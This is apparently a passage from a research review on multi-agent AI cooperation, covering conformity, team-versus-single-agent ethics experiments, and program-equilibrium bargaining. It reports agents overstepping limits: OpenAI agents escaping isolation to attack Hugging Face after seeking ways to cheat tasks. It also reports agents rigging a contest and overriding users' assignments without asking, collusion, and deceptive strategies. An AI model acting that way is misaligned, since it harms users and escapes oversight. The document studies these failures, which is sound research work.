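Suppose *c* is 2 and *b* is 0.2. When the group is evenly split, a copy chooses A 69% of the time, so the group moves towards A. But if 90% of the group starts on B, a copy chooses A only 8% of the time. About 94% of the group then stays on B for a very long time, although every copy leans towards A. A stronger bias prevents this. If *b* is 0.3, a copy in an evenly split group chooses A 77% of the time, and the group always returns to A.

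In general, a group can get stuck on the side it would not otherwise choose if *c* is more than 1 and *b* is less than √(1 − 1/*c*) − artanh(√(1 − 1/*c*))/*c* (about 0.27 when *c* is 2). This condition held for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini model, and about 30% with GPT-5-mini. Simulations that started with a large majority on that side matched the predictions well.

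An outsider could exploit this by adding agents that never change their opinion. In one test, adding 35 such agents to a group of 50 switched the group to the other opinion, and it stayed there after the researchers removed them. For some opinion pairs, adding less than 10% of the group's size was enough. For renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 of these agents had no lasting effect.

De Marzo and colleagues describe the copies as individually aligned and the stuck groups as misaligned, meaning only that a group ends up on the opposite side from the one it would choose from an even split. The pairs include cats against dogs, so a group that prefers dogs counts as misaligned if it settles on cats. The prompt gave the copies only a list of what the others thought, without arguments or evidence. The experiment is good evidence that groups of copies can get stuck on an opinion, but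 it doesn't show that they would abandon a rule of conduct.

Conformity seems to be much weaker when a question has a right answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested 12 models on such questions and found a conformity rate of 13.3%, which rose to 16.7% when the majority belonged to the model's own group, for example other AI systems. The rate rose from 32% to 58% in an earlier human study that the paper cites.

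Agents can also conform in public while privately disagreeing. In group conversations between agents based on eight models, *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found that dissenters went along with the others even when nothing in their instructions encouraged it. When the researchers privately asked the dissenters how many others disagreed, the dissenters underestimated the true figure of 80% by 14 to 38 percentage points. A team may therefore appear to agree even when most of its members have doubts.

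### How far the team results generalise

The experiment by Shen and colleagues is the most direct comparison of single agents with teams, but its results vary by model. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gap between single agents and teams similar to Opus 4.1's, and the newer Opus 4.5 showed a much smaller one on most tasks. Neither of the two GPT models showed a comparable gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, which left less room for a team to do worse. Teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so they were not a good test of teamwork.

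Claude's published rules may be the wrong standard for GPT models, so Shen and colleagues also scored them against rules published by their developer, OpenAI. Single agents then scored higher than teams on only some tasks, by 1.4 points on the bank loans and 0.3 points on a company valuation. But OpenAI may not have trained these models to follow those rules. Teams of models from other developers can also behave worse than single models. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that four of six models carried out harmful requests more often when one model could pass them to another, and two did so less often.

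Language models graded the consultancy's proposals and may have rewarded cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. The raters did not know whether a team or a single agent had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the model graders. Only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters were ethics experts, but the gap is large and in the same direction. The software results don't depend on graders, because the researchers ran the programs and counted false articles and missed sepsis cases. The ethics gap in the software tasks was only about a third as large.

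The researchers also designed the tasks so that business success and ethics would conflict. The business score penalises proposals that address a more ethical problem than the one the client asked about, so a single agent that offers the bank a responsible alternative loses business points for the choice that earns it ethics points. Because of this conflict, the results are a poor guide to how often teams misbehave in ordinary work, where a profitable plan is usually legal. The conflict doesn't explain the ethics gap between single agents and teams, though, since both faced it. Shen and colleagues based the consultancy tasks on enforcement cases because real organisations have repeatedly given in to these temptations.

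### Were the members aligned?

Großmann concedes the most serious objection on whether alignment carries over from single agents to teams, which is that nobody showed the single agents to be fully aligned. When Opus 4.1 wrote a full proposal alone, it averaged 5.75 out of 7 on ethics, and the single agent in the news example recommended four times as much misinformation as the task allowed. The experiment by Shen and colleagues therefore shows only that a fairly well-behaved model can behave much worse in a team.

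It also matters whether the team's members behaved well individually. Shen and colleagues scored the finished proposals and programs but not each member's conduct. An agent that reads a teammate's warning about predatory lending and responds by dropping the teammate from its emails has arguably broken the developer's rules by itself. That would be a failure of single-agent alignment that appears only when the agent works with others, and training the agent to take such warnings seriously could fix it. An agent that projects revenue without learning where the money comes from is a better example of a good member of a bad team. Making it more ethical wouldn't help unless it also asked about the rest of the plan or someone told it.

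Real incidents are even harder to interpret. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and jointly attacked the AI company Hugging Face. This is weak evidence about aligned agents, because many of the agents involved were already looking for ways to cheat on impossible tasks when they found one another, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR. Anderson adds that OpenAI had turned off its monitoring and used models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, and that it is unclear how much alignment training those models had received.

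## Do the failures shrink as individual models improve?

The team experiments tested particular models, and developers replace their models every few months. Better models won't necessarily form better groups, so multi-agent failures may not fade without special effort. Examples from traffic planning and machine learning show that giving each agent better options, or making each one more accurate, can leave the whole group worse off.

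### A new road that slows every driver

*On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), the English translation of Dietrich Braess's 1968 paper, describes six cars travelling between the same two points. The northern route crosses a narrow bridge and then follows a wide road. Crossing the bridge takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of cars using it, and the road takes 50 minutes plus 1 minute for each car using it. The southern route has a similar wide road first and a similar bridge second. Three cars take each route, so every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

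A planner then builds a link from the end of the first bridge to the start of the second. Driving the link takes 10 minutes, plus 1 minute for every car on it, and it lets drivers cross both bridges and skip both wide roads.

| | Northern route | Southern route | Both bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the link opens | 3 cars, 83 minutes | 3 cars, 83 minutes | |
| One northern driver switches | 2 cars, 82 minutes | 3 cars, 93 minutes | 1 car, 81 minutes |
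| One southern driver also switches | 2 cars, 92 minutes | 2 cars, 92 minutes | 2 cars, 92 minutes |

The first driver to switch saves 2 minutes and the second saves 1. After both switch, all six drivers need 92 minutes instead of 83, and any driver who then changes route alone takes even longer. The new option lengthens every trip, not just the average trip, as better navigation did in Pigou's example. A new skill could have the same effect on AI agents if each uses it for its own principal and slows down the rest.

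*The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) describes the paradox's limits. In this network, it occurs only when traffic is between 2.58 and 8.89 cars. It never occurs if a central controller chooses the routes, and tolls can prevent it. For example, suppose drivers value the toll on each bridge at 30 minutes and the toll on each wide road at 3. A driver who crosses both bridges then pays tolls worth 60 minutes, while one who takes a bridge and a wide road pays tolls worth 33. The difference outweighs the 2 minutes saved by crossing both bridges. The paper also cites a 1983 analysis of more general networks, which found that the paradox was about as likely to occur as not.

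### More accurate models that agree too often

Companies that compete on accuracy can produce a similar result, as Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) show in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*. Suppose three film services each recommend either a comedy or a drama, and 60% of users want a comedy. If the services know nothing else about their users, the most accurate recommendation is a comedy, which is wrong for 40% of users. If all three recommended comedies, each would get a third of the users, but one could get 40% by switching to dramas. One service therefore recommends dramas, and every user can find a service that suits them.

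Now suppose better data lets the services divide their users into two equal groups. In the first group, 60% want a drama, and in the second, 80% want a comedy. The most accurate model is now wrong for 30% of users, down from 40%. The services still make different recommendations to the first group, but they all recommend comedies to the second, because a service that offered dramas would attract only 20% of that group instead of a third. The people in the second group who want a drama can't find one on any service, so the share of all users with a wrong recommendation rises from 0 to 10%.

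With *m* equally popular services, this loss appears once the minority's share of a group of similar users falls below 1/*m*, because no service then gains by serving that minority. Further improvement helps again, and perfectly accurate models would leave no loss. In this simple model, users never do worse with several services than with one, but they lose some of the benefit of variety.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also simulated competing image classifiers built on five networks of different quality. Better networks reduced the error of a single classifier but didn't consistently reduce users' losses under competition. In the model, users can usually tell which provider is right for them. This is more realistic for films than for medical diagnoses.

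Whether more sophisticated agents help can also depend on how scarce a shared resource is. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) compared simple agents with varied agents that could learn, in a test with seven very small language models. The varied, learning agents overloaded the resource less than the simple ones when it could serve more than about half of the agents at once, but overloaded it more when it could serve fewer.

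### One upgrade, four combinations

These models prove that improvement can make results worse, but they don't predict what will happen to teams of language models. Shen and colleagues tested this by repeating their comparison of single agents and teams with Claude Opus 4.5, the successor to the Opus 4.1 model behind their main results. With the original runs, they could compare a single agent and a team on both the old model and the new one.

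If the new model were more cautious everywhere, single agents and teams would improve by the same amount and the gap between them would remain. If it behaved better specifically in teams, the gap would shrink. To tell these apart, Shen and colleagues fitted a regression with one term for working in a team, one for using the new model, and an interaction term for doing both. The interaction term equals the teams' gain from the upgrade minus the single agents' gain. The table shows the results for the ethics score, which runs from 0 to 1.

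| Task | Single agents' gain | Teams' gain | Interaction term | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.066 | 0.504 | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.024 | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.000 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The upgrade nearly closed the gap in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, almost entirely by improving the teams. It left the gap unchanged in the news task, but the news teams still became safer, and they scored 0.071 higher with Opus 4.5 than a single agent did with Opus 4.1. For a company that only wants to know whether its team will behave better after an upgrade, the relevant measure is the teams' gain, which was positive in all three tasks.

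The teams' business advantage also shrank, from 0.550 to 0.062 in the consultancy and from 0.163 to 0.013 in the sepsis task. This is partly because the test's design put profit and ethics in conflict. But the safer teams had still lost most of the extra performance that might have justified using a team.

The averages don't show some bad results. In two of the consultancy tasks, one about a car plant and one about an election, Opus 4.5 teams occasionally wrote proposals with very low ethics scores. In the software tasks, ethics scores fell as the number of Opus 4.5 agents rose from one to eight. The upgrade also involved more than general ability, since the developer had specifically evaluated Opus 4.5 for its safety as an agent.

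### Five models on a different team

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, is less encouraging. It compared single agents with teams for five Claude models, with about 30 runs of each arrangement. In the sepsis task, the safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. In the news task, it was the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points higher the single agent scored than the team.

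| Model | Sepsis gap | News gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing the model alone, or even by testing the same team on a different task.

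Both papers count missed cases among patients the agents hadn't seen, so differences in scoring probably don't explain why they disagree about sepsis. But their teams worked differently. In the earlier paper, the coding agents needed one another's approval, and several sometimes tried the same task in different ways. In the later one, a manager split the program into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. The agents had no direct contact, and nobody reviewed their work. An agent that writes only one part of a program may never see which cases the finished version misses.

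The setup can matter a lot. Opus 4.1, the only model in both papers, had a sepsis gap of 15 points in the earlier paper and 5 in the later one, while its news gap was about the same in both. But the lack of review is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because adding reviewers to the later teams didn't reliably close the gap. The models may also differ in ways that neither paper could detect, because the later paper left out Opus 4.5 and the earlier one didn't test Mythos Preview. The gap might have shrunk with one model and grown again with its successors.

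Agents may also score worse on the sepsis task if they follow a narrow instruction well. Srinivasan and colleagues asked for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. A program that stays within the budget can treat at most 14 patients, so it must miss at least half of the sepsis cases. Given the 59-point gap, Mythos Preview's teams can't have caught more than 41% on average, which would be consistent with putting the budget first.

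Transcripts support part of this explanation. Mythos Preview's teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did and were less likely to fix a danger they had noticed. Srinivasan and colleagues note that keeping to an assigned job can be sensible, because an agent that goes beyond it may cause other harm. A model that gets better at following its own instructions could therefore leave more undone when nobody is responsible for the whole program.

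A small gap can also mean that the single agent performs badly and is easy for a team to match. Sonnet 4.6's sepsis gap was only 1 point, but reorganising its teams raised their score to 18 points above the single agent's.

The two papers agree more closely on the consultancy tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues also found a clear gap with Opus 4.1. They found some gap with Opus 4.7 and smaller gaps with the other models.

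### Sharing code and ending conflicts

In experiments from August 2026, Anthropic compared how well several generations of models worked together. In one experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent could propose changes to the shared code, which had to be merged into the main version.

Groups running the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, merged few of their changes. With 80 agents, they proposed 876 and 980 changes but abandoned many that conflicted with one another. Groups running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because their agents hardly worked together. The typical agent wrote nearly everything in its own files, so there was little to conflict with. Only groups running Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, shared files and still merged most of their changes.

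Two of the three newer models mostly avoided the need to coordinate, so the improved merge rate doesn't show that newer models solved the coordination problem. None of the groups made a good game, and telling them which teams to form or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

Working separately does less harm when a job divides easily. In another test, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents didn't depend directly on one another's work, so one that missed a flaw didn't hold up the rest. The Mythos Preview group found 266 flaws and the Opus 4.8 group found 41.

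The clearest improvement was in the three-way fight over programming languages described earlier. In that test, 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did not.

The improvement was clearer in ending conflicts than in avoiding them, since even Mythos 5 agents began by interfering with one another's work. Anthropic concludes that willingness to cooperate is separate from other abilities, and warns that more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly.

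A truce between agents may not be what their users wanted. In many runs, the agents apologised, removed the programs they had used against one another, and asked a person to decide. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to see which version of the software ran best. One agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losing agents then gave up the jobs their users had assigned them. The instructions were incompatible, so at least two users had to be disappointed, but the agents chose which two without asking.

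### General ability or willingness to cooperate?

If general ability were enough for cooperation, stronger models would do better in a group where helping is free. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* with eight models from 2025. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information, and each task required several pieces. Agents could ask one another for what they lacked. They lost nothing by sending a piece, since they kept a copy, and all were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that always asked for missing pieces, answered requests and submitted finished tasks completed 204 in 20 rounds.

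The researchers then automated either the requests or the replies. With automatic requests, an agent mainly had to share what others asked for, which tested its cooperation. With automatic replies, it only had to ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks, which tested its competence. For five of the models, the table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the simple program's total.

| Model | Nothing automated | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
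|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

OpenAI's o3 completed nearly every task when replies were automatic. When nothing was automated, its copies often failed to send one another information, and the weaker o3-mini completed about three times as many tasks as o3. Across all eight models, general ability, measured by users' ratings of chatbots, had almost no correlation with group performance (0.16). With so few models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

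The o3-mini results are also hard to interpret. The model scored low when requests were automatic, which Yadav and colleagues attribute to its copies withholding or delaying information. But when the copies wrote their own requests, they answered about 95% of them truthfully. The low score may therefore reflect difficulty handling many automatic requests rather than unwillingness to share information.

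Stronger evidence comes from giving senders a small bonus for each truthful reply. The bonus added no skill, but models that had been withholding information began to cooperate. They could already help, and their instructions asked them to, but they had lacked an incentive. Explicit instructions about when to ask, send and submit helped a different set of models that were less competent at the task.

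Greater general ability probably helps when a group fails because its members misjudge information. In Anthropic's tests described earlier, newer models were better at spotting a lying source, and Mythos 5 groups were much better at using facts that only one member knew. Greater ability is less likely to help when agents profit from the failure. A seller's agent that gets better at raising profits has no new reason to stop colluding, and Anthropic reports no decline in collusion among newer models. It also doesn't report that copies of newer models have stopped making the same choices at the same time.

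Training for cooperation could explain why Mythos 5 ends conflicts so well and why Sonnet 5 shares code, but comparing generations can't establish this because each new model differs from the last in size, data and training. A better test would train one copy of a model to work with others and another copy on unrelated tasks for the same length of time, then put both in the same groups.

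## Can an agent be built to cooperate with whatever it meets?

If training can make models more cooperative, designers have to decide what a cooperative agent should aim for. The simplest answer is to give every agent the same goal, the total welfare of all the principals.

In the advertising game described earlier, each shop earns 3 if neither advertises and 1 if both do. If only one advertises, it earns 4 and its rival earns nothing. An agent that maximises the shops' total profit won't advertise, whatever its rival does. Not advertising raises the total from 4 to 6 if the rival doesn't advertise either, and from 2 to 4 if the rival does. The agent will make the same choice even if it values its own shop's profit more, as long as it gives the rival's profit more than a third as much weight.

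This removes the dilemma between the agents, but an agent built this way no longer serves only its principal. The principals now face the dilemma when they choose their agents. If the first shop switches to an agent that maximises only the shop's profit, the shop earns 4 instead of 3, and its rival then does better by switching too.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) raises a similar objection to training language models to be kind to everyone. An agent that negotiates contracts shouldn't split the difference if its principal could get a better deal, and a customer service agent shouldn't make an exception to the refund policy for an unusually persistent caller.

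### Programs that read each other's code

A more promising design cooperates only with agents that cooperate in return. When both agents act once and simultaneously, neither can wait to see what the other does, but each might be able to read the other's code. Suppose each shop submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before choosing whether to advertise. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) credits Moshe Tennenholtz with defining a program equilibrium in 2004 as a pair of programs where neither principal gains by replacing only its own.

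The simplest cooperative program holds back if the rival's code is identical to its own and otherwise advertises. If both shops submit it, both earn 3. A shop that submits anything else faces a rival that advertises, so it earns at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the shops meet only once.

This equilibrium is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the program will defect against a copy of itself that has one extra comment in the code, although the comment doesn't change what the copy does. Two designers who had the same idea but coded it differently would advertise against each other.

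Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a program that looks at what its rival will do instead of how its designer wrote it. The program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the rival will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No rival can exploit it, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that the rival will too. (This assumes that the axioms it reasons from, those of ordinary arithmetic, never prove anything false.)

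Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if a formal system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", then it can also prove *P*.

Let *P* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If *P* is provable, FairBot's search will find the proof and FairBot will cooperate, which makes *P* true. This implication follows from FairBot's code, so it is provable in arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, *P* itself is then provable in arithmetic, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

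The argument also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages, and for some that reason from different axioms. A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but a version of FairBot that checks only proofs up to a certain length also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have used the proof checker Lean to verify a theory of such limited programs.

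FairBot cooperates with programs that always cooperate, even though its principal would gain more if it exploited them. To fix this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the rival would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators, so an agent that always holds back for the sake of total welfare would earn nothing against it.

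Caspar Oesterheld proposed a version that uses simulation instead of proof. The program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs the other agent's program and copies its choice. The 5% chance keeps two such programs from running each other forever. On average, they run each other about 20 times before one cooperates outright. Each earlier run then copies that choice, so both programs cooperate.

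The table shows what a shop earns with each program.

| Program | Against itself | Against a rival that always holds back | Against a rival that always advertises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Simulation with a 5% chance of cooperating outright | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |

The simulation program is slightly exploitable, since a rival that always advertises earns 1.15 against it instead of 1. But the rival could earn 3 by holding back, so it has no reason to exploit the program.

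These programs would be of little use if each cooperated only with programs of its own type. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that FairBot, the simulation program and a slightly modified PrudentBot all cooperate with one another. PrudentBot needs the modification because the simulation program occasionally cooperates with a program that always defects. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of the others.

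Barasz and colleagues warn that their setting is artificial. It assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code, and searching for proofs could take an impractically long time. They also explain that no program can be best against every rival, because for any program, someone could write a rival that cooperates with every program except that one.

### Language models that write the programs

A language model's own code is mostly a huge collection of numbers, which another agent can't easily read or prove things about. But a model can write a short program to act for its principal. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well models can do this.

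The researchers first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text.

They then had pairs of agents running another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code. After the programs had played ten rounds, the agents could inspect the code and rewrite their own. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents took some advantage of the cooperative ones but did not do much better than their opponents overall.

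Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced the other two types.

The experiment shows that models can write and understand such programs, but it is weak evidence for cooperation through readable code. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma, they converged on simple strategies that copy the opponent's last move. These strategies work because each match lasts ten rounds, so the cooperation may have come mainly from repetition.

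In practice, agents may know only part of how another agent works. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other. With no information, the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Companies that want their agents to cooperate would therefore have to reveal something about them, which may also make the agents easier to exploit. Sellers could also use readable code to maintain a cartel.

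### Two fair designs that don't fit together

Readable code solves the advertising dilemma because both shops prefer earning 3 to earning 1. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) distinguishes collective action problems like this one from bargaining problems, where several outcomes would be better for everyone but the agents disagree about which to choose. Solving the first kind doesn't necessarily solve the second.

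Even the advertising game contains a bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that commitments of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee alone. Each shop can guarantee itself 1 by advertising, so many agreements are possible.

Suppose the first shop's designer writes a program that advertises a quarter of the time and requires the rival never to advertise. If the second shop's program accepts these terms, the first shop averages 3.25 and the second 2.25. If it refuses, the first shop's program always advertises, and the second shop earns at most 1. The second shop therefore gains nothing by refusing, so this is an equilibrium. But the second shop's designer may have written the same program with the roles reversed. Then neither program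 accepts the other's terms, both always advertise, and both shops earn 1.

In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) calls this the equilibrium selection problem and treats the choice of agents as a game between their principals. Suppose two companies each train a population of agents until the agents treat one another fairly. Each population may work well by itself, but if the two have settled on different ideas of fairness, their agents could clash disastrously, and neither company could discover this by testing its own agents.

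Clifton describes a related problem with agents' starting beliefs. Suppose an extortionist threatens a company, and the company doesn't know whether the extortionist has committed itself to attacking if refused. Giving in would cost the company 20, and an attack would cost it 100, so it should give in only if it thinks the extortionist is more than 20% likely to be committed. The extortionist believes the company's estimate is 30%, so it commits itself and makes the threat. The company's estimate is actually 10%, so it refuses and the attack follows, the worst result for both. If they had shared an estimate and both known it, the extortionist would have foreseen the refusal and not made the threat.

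Principals could avoid both problems by building one agent together or agreeing on the designs of all their agents. If that is unrealistic, Clifton suggests that they at least agree on how their agents will bargain and estimate such probabilities when the stakes are highest.

### Rushing to commit

When agents disagree about which outcome to choose, each may try to settle it by committing first. The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version, if only one driver swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if neither does, they crash and each gets −9.

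If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other can either swerve and get 1 or crash and get −9. The other swerves, so the first driver to commit wins. But if both throw away their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems could fall into the same trap. An agent that cares only about consequences will give way to any credible commitment it learns about in time. This rewards others for committing early, when they have had little time to think or learn about one another.

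In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get.

These can conflict. Suppose two laboratories must divide 100 hours on a computing cluster and get nothing unless they agree. The first can use at most 50 hours, and the second can use all 100. The Nash solution gives each 50 hours, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 33 and the second about 67. If each laboratory's agent is committed to the definition that favours its own side, the agents demand about 117 hours in total, and each treats the other as trying to bully it.

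Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents that foresee this are under pressure to act before they have worked out a better policy, because an agent that waits may find that the other has already committed. People face similar pressures and seldom fight to the death, but software may be able to commit itself more firmly by rewriting its own code, and may have less of a reputation to protect. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is serious.

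Another proposal is to make a fair demand and reject unfair ones just often enough that the other side gains nothing by making them. Suppose an agent considers an equal split of 100 fair, and the other side demands 60. If the agent accepts slightly less than five times in six, the other side gets slightly less than 50 on average, so it would have done better by asking for 50. But this works only if the other side knows the policy before making its demand. As DiGiovanni points out, the other side may have committed to its demand without checking the agent's policy, for the same reason the fair agent committed without checking the other side's. In that case, about one negotiation in six ends without agreement.

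### Improving a bargain without settling it

Agents that can't agree on a fair outcome may still be able to agree to make every outcome better. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced this idea in 2022 as a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the interaction that leaves nobody worse off, however the agents would have bargained. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains that people can therefore recognise such a change as an improvement without predicting who would have won.

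Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how this could work in Chicken. They give the second player the extra option of conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second player nothing. The second player would never concede on its own, because swerving always gives it more. But 8 is the largest total available, so the players could gain if the second player conceded and they shared the 8.

Before playing, they sign a binding agreement. Each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and the two papers will determine what they actually do and who pays whom. For example, if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays it 3. They end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both write "dare", they let chance decide, and crash 5 times in 12 instead of every time.

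| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This leaves the players' incentives unchanged, so they should make the same choices as before. If each player is confident that the other will swerve, they would both reject a coin toss for the win, which gives them only 3 on average, but they can accept this agreement because the winner still gets 5.

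The method does not require an option like conceding. According to Sauerberg and Oesterheld, if the players can also sell an outsider a contract whose payout depends on the outcome, a safe improvement exists in almost any game where the total payoff isn't fixed.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), a research plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives two other examples. In the first, two sides that fail to agree simulate a war and honour its result instead of fighting a real one. The second is a surrogate goal, which redirects threats towards something harmless. For instance, a company could build an agent that minds losing a worthless file slightly more than losing the company's servers, but gives in to threats exactly as often as before. An extortionist would then threaten the file, and if the agent refused to give in, the company would lose nothing of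 value.

These agreements are only a partial answer. If conflict becomes less damaging, an agent may take more risks. It might demand 60% of a resource instead of 50%, so the other side will want proof that the agreement hasn't raised its demands. There may also be several safe improvements that favour different sides, which brings back the original bargaining problem in a milder form.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes programs that bargain as usual but renegotiate if the result would be wasteful. According to DiGiovanni, this can leave each side at least as well off as if it had given in to the other's demands, and under certain assumptions taking part is in each side's own interest. But renegotiation happens only if both programs allow it, and an agent that has already committed to fighting can't take part.

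### Leaving the problem to aligned agents

Agents capable enough to use such methods might also be capable enough to invent them. In the debate over Critch's production web, Vanessa Kosoy argued that once people can align a single AI system with its user, they can ask it to design cooperative agents. She also argued that the system would have a reason to become cooperative itself if it saw even a small chance that others would do the same. Carl Shulman thought that aligned systems could do the technical research on cooperation once they were smart enough.

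Kosoy's argument works well for the advertising dilemma. Suppose a shop switches from an agent that always advertises to PrudentBot. The shop still earns 1 against a rival that always advertises and 4 against one that always holds back. Against FairBot or another PrudentBot, it earns 3 instead of 1. The switch never lowers the shop's earnings in these cases, so even a small chance of meeting a conditional cooperator makes it worthwhile.

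The argument is weaker for Chicken, where an agent that gives up its commitment may also give up the better share. Daring is the better choice for an agent that thinks the other is more than 5/6 likely to swerve. Two agents can both believe this, act loyally on it, and crash. Making them more loyal wouldn't prevent the crash, because each is already doing what seems best for its principal.

Better judgement might help, but DiGiovanni doubts that intelligence alone will lead agents to bargain the same way. In most fields, capable agents can be expected to converge on whatever method works best. In bargaining, the best method depends on whom an agent expects to meet, so agents with different experience may reasonably settle on different methods. For example, an agent that has mostly met opponents that back down will learn to make large demands.

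The other difficulty is timing. The first AI systems to enter an important negotiation may not be the ones that eventually solve bargaining, and their commitments could bind their successors. The first systems' developers could also rule out a solution by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a rule that an AI system must never change its values without human approval. The rule is sensible, but it could stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it can't reach anyone to approve the change.

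In April 2026, DiGiovanni reported that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes plans to test whether models make commitments that would rule out such improvements.

This reply doesn't show that delegation will fail. DiGiovanni expects advanced systems to use safe improvements by default and to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. Shulman thought the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, between the people developing AI. On both views, people still need to keep early systems from making irreversible commitments before they can delegate the rest. An agent that refuses to commit early may lose out to one that does, but in Chicken it would then get 1, rather than the −9 it would get if both committed.

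### One agent or a matched population?

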